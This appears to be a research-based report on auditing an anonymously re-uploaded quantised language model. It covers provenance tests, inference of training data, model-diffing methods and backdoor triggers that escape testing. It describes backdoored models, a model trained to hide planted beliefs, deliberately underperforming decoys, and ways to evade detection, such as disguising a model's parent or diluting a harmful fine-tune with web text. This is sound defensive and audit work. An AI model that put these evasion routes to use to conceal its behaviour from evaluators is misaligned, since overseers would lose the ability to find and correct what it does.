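A failing disk, a faulty transfer or a memory error can flip individual bits in a model's weights, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the least significant bit of a weight of 0.137 changes it by less than 1%, a smaller error than 4-bit rounding caused in the example. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns the same weight into roughly 5 × 10^37, and the model would probably produce nonsense. In a 4-bit file, one flipped bit in a weight can move it by at most eight steps, or 0.40 in the example, but a flip in the stored spacing alters the whole group of weights that share it.

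An evaluator has more reason to worry about damage that leaves a model's text fluent than about damage that produces nonsense, which is easy to notice. The closest measurements come from Kaya's builds with random errors. In Llama-3.2-3B, three sets of random noise as large as the 4-bit rounding error raised compliance with jailbreaks by 0.3, 0.8 and 6.5 points. Kaya also cites work by Peng and colleagues in which random changes to the weights left a model's average safety intact until the changes passed a certain size. These experiments are only a rough guide to corruption, because they changed a great many weights slightly, while corruption may change a few drastically.

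Comparing hashes would reveal damage to the stored files, but not an error that occurs in memory after the software has loaded and checked them. Servers often use memory that corrects single-bit errors, but many laptops do not.

Re-uploads are a more ordinary risk. Fogel and colleagues explain that model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the quantised GGUF files that most people run. The volunteers often keep the familiar model name, and users treat a high download count as a sign of safety. Nothing on the platform confirms that the template and other settings in a re-upload match the original's. The effect on behaviour depends on what the uploader changed beforehand, which could range from dropping the system prompt to removing all refusals.

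Researchers have shown that unsafe file formats create a security risk, but not that they change refusals. Older model files often use pickle, a Python format that can run code on the user's computer when a program loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights and some descriptive text. GGUF files don't rely on pickle, but their templates are programs. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular tool for running GGUF files, allowed a template to run arbitrary code. Developers of such tools can prevent this by restricting what templates can do.

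These flaws mainly threaten the computer, but they can also spoil a safety test. Code that runs when an evaluator loads a model could alter the prompts, the replies or the recorded scores, so the company should open the stranger's files on an isolated machine and keep the test prompts and scoring software elsewhere.

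## Can a model's ancestry and training be worked out from the model itself?

The company knows the parent of its 4-bit copy only from a model card that an unknown uploader wrote. If the card names the wrong parent, the safety report with 4 harmful replies in 400 describes an unrelated model. Because the company has the files, it can test the card's claim, often reliably. It can learn much less about the uploader's fine-tuning data.

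### How often the documentation falls short

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from an IBM Granite model and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. About 67% of the models had a model card, and the median card was 238 words long. Cards tended to become shorter from parent to derivative and to contain more template and automatically generated text. The family trees rely on tags that uploaders supply, so a derivative is missing from its parent's tree if the uploader didn't name the parent.

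*Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites an analysis of 63,000 Hugging Face models, of which only 30.2% specified their base model. Developers presumably trained some of the others from scratch, so the share of derived models that don't name a base model is probably lower than 69.8%.

Documentation of data and methods is also patchy. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to generate a machine-readable inventory for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the required fields, but these contain little more than the model's identifying details. Fields for limitations, responsible use and other model-card information were often empty. The researchers did not check whether the content of completed fields was true.

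Chae and colleagues found that even the most-downloaded models often have safety sections that contain only a general warning about harmful content, without describing the tests the developer ran or the conditions under which the safeguards fail.

### Testing for a parent through outputs

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's output unchanged. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use this to build a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. The test uses only the models' replies, so it also works through an API.

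1. The tester draws random short fragments of text whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. The tester gives each fragment to the suspected derivative, the suspected parent and several control models, and records the first token that each produces at temperature zero. The controls are models with similar abilities that cannot be ancestors of the derivative.
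3. The tester calculates how often the derivative and the suspected parent produce the same token, then does the same for the derivative and each control.
4. For each control, a z-test gives a p-value. This is the probability of seeing such a large lead for the suspected parent if it really agreed with the derivative no more often than the control did.
5. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. The test finds a parent only if all of them pass.

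Suppose the company runs this test with 1,000 fragments and three controls.

| Model compared with the 4-bit copy | Same token | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parent | 420 of 1,000 | | |
| Control A | 350 of 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.017 |
| Control B | 370 of 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 380 of 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the test supports the card. If control B had also agreed on 380 fragments, its p-value would have been 0.034, above its threshold of 0.025, and the test would have found no parent. The correction is arguably stricter than necessary, because the suspected parent already has to beat every control.

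Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, using 3,000 fragments per model. When the tester had to pick the parent from a list of candidates, 90 to 95% of the reported parent-derivative pairs were real (precision), and the test found 80 to 90% of the real pairs (recall). When the tester started with one suspected parent, as the company does, precision was close to 100%.

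For models below 1 billion parameters, increasing the number of fragments from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample makes small resemblances statistically significant, including those between unrelated models with similar training data.

The choice of controls matters more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and below 10% for the smaller and more varied ones. If the suspected parent is a coding model, some of the controls should be coding models too. Otherwise the ordinary resemblance between any two coding models could be mistaken for descent.

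A second research group has since repeated the test on other models, using 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Witness Overlap*). The test found 146 of the true pairs and wrongly flagged one false pair, giving 99.32% precision and 91.25% recall.

### Comparing the weights

Anyone with both models' files can also compare their weights directly. If two developers train models from separate random starting points, the corresponding weights should be almost uncorrelated, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's.

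Independence tests, which Li and colleagues list among the methods for finding related models, give a p-value for the hypothesis that two models were trained separately. The internal units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, and reordering them along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. So if two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. A tester can measure how well the units match in their original order, then shuffle one model's units many times and measure again. If none of 999 shuffled orders matches as well as the original, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. This would be strong evidence against separate training, but it would not show whether one model is the parent of the other or both derive from a third.

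A fingerprint is a small set of measurements of a model that a tester can compare with those of many other models. In 2026 the networking company Cisco released Model Provenance Kit, an open-source fingerprinting tool. The tool first compares the models' configuration files, and it can class two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. This shortcut is questionable because, as Cisco also points out, a configuration file cannot show whether anybody copied the weights. In unclear cases the tool compares the weights in five ways, including the geometry of the numbers that represent each token, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. It ignores similarities between tokenizers because developers often reuse a tokenizer for a model they train independently.

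With a cut-off of 0.70, the tool misclassified 4 of the 111 pairs in Cisco's benchmark. All four seem to have been related pairs, which would mean that the tool found 51 of the 55 related pairs. Cisco reports that the tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised derivative. Cisco built both the tool and the benchmark, and all these performance figures are its own. It used data to set the weights of the tool's five measures, and if it used the benchmark pairs, the tool may do less well on others. The tool can also search a database of about 150 base models, from 135 million to over 70 billion parameters, which would help if the company's card named no parent.

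Other fingerprints use behaviour instead of weights. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a family tree this way and places Microsoft's orca-2-13b close to vicuna-7b-v1.1, a connection their Hugging Face pages don't document. Going by their names, the models have 13 and 7 billion parameters, so neither can be an ordinary fine-tune of the other. Their similarity could come from related parents or similar training data, and the fingerprint alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

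### Which model came first?

Most of these comparisons are symmetric (model A resembles model B as much as B resembles A), so they can show that two models are related but not which is the parent. Li and colleagues get around this by adding a third model from the same family, called the witness.

In a simplified example, each model has only two weights. The parent is at (0, 0), and two people fine-tune it separately, producing derivatives at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two derivatives are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first derivative, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other derivative is (−1, 1). Both directions undo the first derivative's fine-tuning, so the angle between them is smaller and its cosine is about 0.71. To decide which of two models is the parent, the method calculates this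 cosine from each of them, using the third model as the witness, and picks the one with the lower value.

Real models have billions of weights, but the same pattern held in 176 language-model snapshots from 16 families. The method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-derivative pairs. It was less reliable at telling a parent-derivative pair from two derivatives of the same parent, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The researchers took the correct answers from Hugging Face metadata and repository descriptions, so some may be wrong.

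The method can fail when fine-tuning moved the derivative and the witness in similar directions. It picks the right parent only if ρ < λ/2, where ρ is the cosine between the two models' weight changes from the parent, and λ is the size of the derivative's change divided by the size of the witness's. If the derivative's change was a tenth as large as the witness's, a cosine above 0.05 would make the method pick the wrong parent.

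### What a confirmed parent settles

Ancestry evidence is most valuable when a developer denies using someone else's model. Nikolić and colleagues describe a startup that downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch, which would free the startup from the original licence. A strong match in the outputs or weights would contradict that claim. Ancestry evidence can also clear a developer of suspicion. The open_llama models reproduce the architecture of Meta's Llama models, but Cisco reports that its tool correctly classed open_llama and Llama-2 as unrelated, because their weights were trained separately.

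Confirming which model a derivative was built from does not show that the derivative is safe. According to Cisco, Cursor's coding model Composer 2 was partly built on Kimi 2.5. A customer who knows this still doesn't know how Cursor's own training changed the model's safety behaviour.

*LLM DNA* proposes that auditors use a family tree to apply the known risk profiles of ancestors to their descendants. This is reasonable for deciding what to test first, since a derivative may well have inherited its parent's weaknesses. But auditors should not assume it has the same safety score. Among the public Llama-3.2-1B derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested, some were safer than the instruction-tuned model and others were less safe.

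Provenance tests detect what fine-tuning left unchanged. A person can remove a model's refusals while changing almost nothing else, so the resulting model could match its parent as closely as a harmless derivative does. For the company, the main benefit of confirming the parent is knowing which model to compare its copy with.

### Inferring the training data

An evaluator who knows the parent can subtract its weights from the derivative's. The difference is the combined effect of every change made to the model in between, and researchers have tried to infer the training data from it.

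An early paper, *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024), estimates how many images were used to train a LoRA adapter for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers first trained adapters on known numbers of images. With the other settings fixed, fewer images produced larger weight changes, probably because a model overfits a small dataset faster. To estimate the dataset size for a new adapter, their method finds the known adapter with the most similar pattern of weight changes in each layer, then takes the most common dataset size across layers.

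For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method's estimate of the number of fine-tuning images was off by an average of 0.36 images when the true number was between 1 and 6, 1.48 for 1 to 50, and 41.77 for 1 to 1,000. The method chose among only five or six possible sizes, such as 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so it could not have distinguished 23 images from 27. Flipping images horizontally during fine-tuning reduced its accuracy in the 1-to-50 range from 86.1% to 59.7%. A high learning rate can also enlarge weight changes, so when the training settings are unknown, the method might mistake the effect of a high learning rate for that of a small dataset. These experiments used image models, so they are only weak evidence about language models.

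Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the mixture of the data, meaning the share that came from each of several categories. They start by blending the parent's weights with the derivative's:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(parent) + α · θ(derivative)

Moving α from near 0 to near 1 in 15 steps gives a series of artificial snapshots that stand in for the unrecorded ones. At each step, WARP takes sample texts from every category and calculates how training on them would move the weights. Texts that would push the weights towards the derivative model's receive a high score. WARP then converts each category's scores into a share of the data, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on fine-tuned models whose data mixtures are known.

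The experiments used four text datasets and two old models, BERT-base and GPT-2 small, each with somewhat over 100 million parameters. The best version's estimate of a category's share was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gave an average error of 15.4 points. Membership inference, which estimates whether individual texts were in the training data, was a stronger baseline, with errors of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2. The fixed formula did worse than membership inference on BERT, with an error of 8.6 points, although Huang and colleagues write that it outperformed all the baselines. Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. On a dataset with ten topics, the best error for GPT-2 was 6.3 points, barely better than the 6.9 from guessing equal shares.

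WARP would be risky as a safety check, because it always divides 100% of the data among the categories that the evaluator supplies. If the company listed medicine, law and cooking, and the stranger had trained on answers to harmful requests, WARP would attribute all of the data to those three categories. In the experiments, the researchers knew all the categories and drew their sample texts from the same source as the training data, but the company has neither advantage.

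Another approach is to look for public texts that would have had a similar effect. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a large collection of candidate texts and, for classification tasks, label them with the fine-tuned model. They then pick texts whose combined effect in training would move the parent's weights towards the derivative's. They use the combined effect because the texts with the highest individual scores tend to be near-duplicates. In a test on news topics, those texts trained a worse model than randomly chosen ones did.

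The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) after training on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The last column is for the model whose data the researchers were trying to approximate.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
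| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The researchers also tested Llama-3.2 models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary documents, measuring perplexity (lower is better). For the 3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 2.30 with the selected texts, 3.31 with random texts and 2.01 with the original. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 2.61 with the selected texts, but choosing the most predictable texts did almost as well, at 2.63.

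In the Llama experiments, the selected texts had a similar effect on the model to the true training data, but resembled that data barely more than random texts did. So even if the company read through such a selection and found nothing harmful, it couldn't conclude that the stranger's data were harmless. The selection might still be useful for training an imitation of the stranger's model to experiment on.

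### Where these methods fail

**An unknown parent** is the most basic obstacle. A provenance test can confirm a parent only if the tester includes it among the candidates, and a fingerprint search covers only the models in its database. WARP and the method of Morris and colleagues both require the parent's weights.

Heavy retraining weakens the evidence even when the parent is on the list. Nikolić and colleagues expect their test to miss derivatives whose outputs have changed too much, though they argue that few people would pay for that much training. Quantisation mainly makes it harder to infer the training data. In the earlier rounding example, subtracting the parent's weight from the 4-bit one gives 0.013, although fine-tuning added only 0.004. If the stranger's training made mostly small changes, the rounding errors in the company's copy could hide them.

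A merged model has more than one parent, and its difference from any one of them includes training that went into the others. An evaluator who knew of only one parent would mistake that training for the merged model's own fine-tuning. The reasoning behind the witness method also assumes that the derivatives started from a single parent. Cisco's benchmark includes "LoRA merging", but that usually means adding an adapter to its own parent's weights, which is a much easier case.

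In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. The new model can start from unrelated weights, so a weight test may correctly find no shared ancestry even though the new model has picked up the other's way of refusing or complying. An output test might detect the resemblance but misclassify it as ordinary descent. The pairs that Cisco's tool got wrong included a 12-layer model and a much smaller 4-layer model distilled from it.

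Deliberate disguise is harder to assess because Nikolić and colleagues tested only models whose makers were not trying to evade their method. They acknowledge that someone could alter a model's outputs to hide its parent. Someone could also reorder the model's internal units. Its replies would stay the same, but a simple weight-by-weight comparison would fail unless the tester first worked out which units correspond in the two models.

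A failed match is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. If the company's copy does not match the parent named on its card, the card may be false, or somebody may have changed the model so much that the match no longer shows. In either case, the company should not rely on the parent's test result of 4 harmful replies in 400.

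## Can evaluators find what an unrecorded change did?

Once the company has confirmed the parent of its 4-bit copy, it can give both models the same input and look for differences, without knowing anything about the stranger's training data. Researchers call this model diffing, which means comparing two models' outputs or internals to find what changed between them.

The company doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks cover only risks somebody has already thought of. If the stranger's data taught the model to recommend reckless investments to people who ask about their savings, the parent developer's 400 harmful requests would probably not reveal it.

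Researchers usually test a diffing method by planting a known change. For example, they fine-tune a model on false facts about baking and check whether someone without the training data can work out what the model learned. The company has the files for both models, so it can use any of these methods, but someone who reaches a model through an API may have only its replies.

### Comparing replies

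The least demanding method is to have a language model read pairs of replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) do this in four steps in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

1. They give both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a language model notes how the two replies differ.
3. Software groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice more often".
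4. On 500 new prompts, a judge model decides whether each hypothesis fits one model's reply better than the other's, or fits neither.

The last step guards against false alarms by scoring each hypothesis on new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of new prompts where it applies, and its accuracy is the share of the prompts where it applies on which it points to the right model.

One test compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The method found that the models differed in giving dangerous advice on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but the fine-tuned model gave the dangerous advice in all 17 cases. If the two models had been equally likely to give such advice, the chance of all 17 cases coming from the same model would be about 1 in 65,500. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens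 instead of 496. A rival method, which passes the replies through a third model and counts the internal features they activate, also detected the harmful advice but missed the change in length.

Both methods failed on Gemma-2-9b-it, which other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The methods reported shorter, poorer replies, which were real side effects of the training, but not the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in its replies to their prompts, so no method that reads only replies could have found it there.

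The third comparison had no planted change. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found undocumented differences in formatting, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Three comparisons are too few to give a success rate, and the researchers warn that nobody has tested these methods enough to rely on them alone in a safety audit. The method is also limited by its fixed set of prompts. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* instead describes an AI agent that looks for differences between two models and then checks them itself.

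### Comparing token scores

Most of what a model computes doesn't appear in its replies. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Fine-tuning can raise a token's logit thousands of times without the token ever appearing in a reply.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for tokens whose logits rise consistently. For a token v after a piece of text x, they calculate

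Δ(v, x) = logit in the derivative − logit in the parent

They take 1,000 texts from the web and do this at each of the first 30 positions, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how often each token appears across all the lists and read the most frequent ones.

In a Qwen3-1.7B model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" was higher than in the parent in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, although the texts were ordinary web pages. The average rise was 2.94, which makes "cake" about 19 times as likely as before relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance in some context before fine-tuning, it would still almost never appear in a reply, but the change in its logit would be easy to measure.

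A harder test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 52 planted beliefs about the supposed preferences of reward models, which score replies during training. The model's makers had then trained it to hide these beliefs. In an earlier contest with a model of this kind, some human teams failed to find what was wrong after tens of hours of work. One pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The table shows some of these tokens.

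| Token | Contexts in which it was among the 100 largest rises | Related belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | All 52 concern AI reward models |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Reward models penalise one feature of Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| "XYZ" | 10.4% | None given |
| "for" | 7.7% | None given |

Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An evaluator without that list would see "chocolate" and learn that something about chocolate had changed, but not what the change was or whether it mattered. The results also depended on which texts were used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which match a planted belief about replies in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches one about probabilities.

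The researchers also gave the token list to an agent based on GPT-5 that did not know what the fine-tuning was about but could question both models. On the Qwen3-1.7B baking models, the agent identified the training better with the list than without it. How often the irrelevant tokens would mislead an evaluator is harder to assess, because the judge that counted the relevant ones had a description of the true answer. Its score measures only how much useful material the list contains.

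Diff Mining requires both models to use the same tokenizer. It uses only the order of the changes, so it can work through an API that returns log-probabilities. However, many APIs return only the top few tokens, and the two models' lists may hardly overlap.

### Amplifying a difference

A list of tokens does not show what the model would actually write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced a way to see this, which researchers now call logit diff amplification. Goodfire, an interpretability company, was concerned with behaviours that appear so rarely that standard tests often miss them. The evaluator generates text from exaggerated logits:

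amplified logit = derivative's logit + α × (derivative's logit − parent's logit)

α sets the strength, and when α is zero, the derivative behaves as usual. Suppose a user asks what to do with their savings, and the next word can only be "diversify" or "gamble".

| Model | Logit of "diversify" | Logit of "gamble" | Chance of "gamble" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 6 | 0 | 0.25% |
| Derivative | 6 | 1 | 0.67% |
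| Derivative, amplified with α = 3 | 6 | 4 | 11.9% |

An evaluator would have to sample the derivative about 150 times to expect one "gamble", but the amplified version only about eight times.

The amplified rate differs from the rate users would see, so the evaluator still has to check how often the unamplified model does the same thing. Choosing α is also difficult. Kocher and colleagues explain that if the relevant tokens start with very low logits, the strength needed to bring them out may also make the text incoherent.

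*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) describes a related method for estimating how often a model shows rare harmful behaviour. The method blends the model's logits with those of a less safe variant. On Qwen3-4B, it needed one thirtieth as many sampled replies as ordinary testing.

Fine-tuning also changes tone, length and formatting, and amplification exaggerates those changes too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier comparisons of a model with its base fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors are looking for. It proposes two methods. One amplifies logit differences. The other keeps only the dominant direction in the difference between the two models' weights, on the grounds that planted behaviours are concentrated in that direction.

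### Reading the difference in activations

An evaluator who has the files can also examine the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as a model processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run 10,000 texts unrelated to the finetuning through both models. They subtract the parent's middle-layer activations from the derivative's and average the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens.

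The researchers interpret this average difference in two ways. The first translates it into the tokens it most resembles. For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second, steering, adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the derivative's activations while the model writes. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about high-growth stocks.

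The experiments covered 33 planted fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some models had been trained on false facts, some on harmful advice, and others to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered text and could put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation results did so in 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

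The standard for success was low. For a model trained on bad medical advice, an agent could succeed by naming medicine as the subject, without noticing that the advice was bad. A company that learned only this would know which field to test but not that there was a problem. Under a stricter standard that required specific details, the agents succeeded in 30% and 1% of cases.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is designed to separate the changes that an average difference combines into one direction. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas such as baking or apologising. Each feature has one activation pattern for the parent and another for the derivative, and the crosscoder learns to rebuild both models' activations from a few features at a time.

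The evaluator can then compare the sizes of a feature's two patterns:

derivative's share = size in derivative ÷ (size in parent + size in derivative)

Sizes of 0.5 and 0.5 give a share of 0.5, which means both models use the feature equally. Sizes of 0.1 and 0.9 give a share of 0.9, which means the feature belongs mostly to the derivative. Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding such features after narrow training, because they can reduce their errors more by representing what the models have in common.

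The method in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between their activations. The researchers tested it on ten planted fine-tunes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the planted behaviour and changed the model's replies when strengthened or weakened. The new method succeeded on all ten, one earlier type of crosscoder on six, and another on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

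In the models trained on harmful advice, the method found two important features. Strengthening the first made the replies more harmful, even in the parent model. Weakening the second made the models comply with jailbreak prompts, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless questions. The second feature suggests that training on harmful advice also affected how the models refuse.

The ten successes are less impressive because the researchers knew what they had planted when they judged the features, and because by default they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training texts. They report that leaving these data out made no qualitative difference, which matters to the company because it doesn't have the stranger's data.

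The paper also reports a check for false alarms that compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every feature's share lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected the model's behaviour in a way that would suggest a difference. The paper also gives a "method-level" false-positive rate of 0%, but that figure counts misses, meaning planted changes that the method failed to find.

Comparing two identical models is the easiest test, but the company's copy will never be identical to its parent because rounding changed nearly every weight. A better check would be to compress the parent to the copy's 4-bit format and compare the result with the original. Any difference a method detects there comes from compression alone. The company could then compare its copy with the compressed parent, so that rounding affects both sides in roughly the same way.

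### Are planted changes too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues doubt that their high success rate would carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. In a typical planted fine-tune, every training document is about the same subject. The model can therefore reduce its errors by always leaning towards that subject, even when the text is about something else.

They tested this explanation by replacing the part of the derivative's activations that carried the lean with the parent's values. The derivatives became worse at predicting their own training documents. Qwen3-1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model became better at predicting unrelated text, which suggests that the lean was a form of overfitting. The result for unrelated text was unclear in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters.

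If that explanation is right, a more varied training set should leave a weaker trace. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts and trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the traces considerably. The trace disappeared in Llama-3.2-1B at that ratio, but partly because the model had learned the false facts less well, so the training had changed it less. With equal amounts of each kind of document, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

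Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on Qwen3-1.7B with mixtures of up to two ordinary documents for every false one, and it beat the activation method at every ratio. They used only one model family and one set of false facts, so this is limited evidence about other kinds of training. In many cases, mixing in web text also raised the logits of pornographic words, probably because web text contains them and the parent's earlier training had suppressed them. A company that found such words on its list might wrongly conclude that the stranger had trained the model on sexual material.

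The 70-billion-parameter Llama is some evidence against the objection, since tokens for many of its beliefs still appeared even though its makers had trained it to conceal them. But all 52 beliefs shared a theme. Kocher and colleagues cite less encouraging results from a different contest, in which auditors received two models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks and three harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

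The company can't tell in advance how hard its case is. If the stranger trained the model for one purpose, such as answering questions about tax, the model probably resembles the planted ones and a diff may well reveal the subject. A diff of a general-purpose assistant would be much harder to interpret. Someone who wanted to hide a harmful purpose could also add ordinary web text to the training data, which takes little more than extra computing time.

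### When there is no parent to compare with

If a provenance test fails to identify the parent, the company can try a close relative. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment using the original pretrained model as the parent instead of the chat model made from it, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades did not fall significantly for any of the five sets of false facts, in either a Qwen or a Llama model. These narrow fine-tunes left strong traces, and a weaker trace might not have been detectable.

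A model from another family is a more distant substitute. The method that compares replies works on any two models. To compare internals, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) matches up stretches of text that the two tokenizers split differently, then trains a crosscoder in which some features can describe only the first model, some only the second, and the rest both.

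Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering it turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off. They found a feature in Llama for claims of American superiority. When they compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in gpt-oss-20b for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

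Nobody has a complete list of the true differences between two such models, so the researchers measured their crosscoder's errors on artificial data. They invented 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than earlier designs did, but it generally also produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

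The company's larger difficulty is that real differences between model families have many causes. If its copy descends from Llama and it uses Qwen for comparison, the feature for American superiority could appear near the top of the list even if the stranger had nothing to do with it. The company can still use such a comparison to find behaviours to test, but not to attribute them to the unrecorded fine-tuning.

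### From a difference to a test

A diff gives the company a list of behaviours to test. Suppose Diff Mining returns "stocks" and "invest", and a comparison of replies suggests the copy gives bolder advice than its parent. The company could write 300 ordinary questions about savings and debt, put them to both models with its own settings, and have people mark the dangerous replies without knowing which model wrote them. If they mark 12 of the copy's replies and 1 of the parent's, the company has measured a harmful change that the 400 refusal prompts would have missed. If they mark one from each, the new vocabulary may be harmless.

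An empty list is much weaker evidence. The methods missed known changes, including the assumption about the user's gender in Gemma-2-9b-it. Diff Mining found tokens for at least a third of the beliefs in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it may have found nothing for most of the others. Rare behaviours are especially easy to miss in replies. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none that trigger it. Even if the sample did produce one bad reply, that reply alone probably wouldn't form a group in the comparison.

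Even a perfect diff would show only what changed. The parent gave 4 harmful replies to 400 prompts, and if the copy gives the same 4, the diff will be empty. The company therefore also needs to test the copy directly. Neither the test nor the diff is likely to reveal a behaviour if the evaluator's inputs don't include its trigger.

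## What if the changed behaviour appears only under untested conditions?

Suppose the company's 4-bit copy gives dangerous advice whenever a message mentions one particular town, and otherwise behaves like its parent. Researchers call this a backdoor if the stranger planted it on purpose, but training can also produce such behaviour by accident. Either way, the company won't see it in testing unless one of the test prompts mentions the town.

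### How often a sample misses a trigger

Let p be the share of possible test inputs that contain the trigger. One randomly drawn input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the town that triggers the changed behaviour appears in 1 in 10,000 inputs and the company runs 1,000 tests, the probability that none of them mentions the town is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The company would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of including the town at least once. If its customers send 10,000 messages a day and mention the town equally often, the trigger will appear about once a day.

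Evaluators often turn a clean result into an upper bound on the failure rate. They look for the rate at which a run of n tests without a failure would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the copy gave no harmful replies to 400 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful replies would be 3/400, or 0.75%.

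The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If none of the harmful requests in the test pool mention the town, the failure rate in that pool could be zero. The bound would then be correct but no help to customers who live in the town. Drawing 40,000 prompts from the same pool would tighten the bound without changing this. A person who knows the trigger can also put it in every message, so its rarity among ordinary users doesn't limit deliberate misuse.

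### Does further training remove a planted behaviour?

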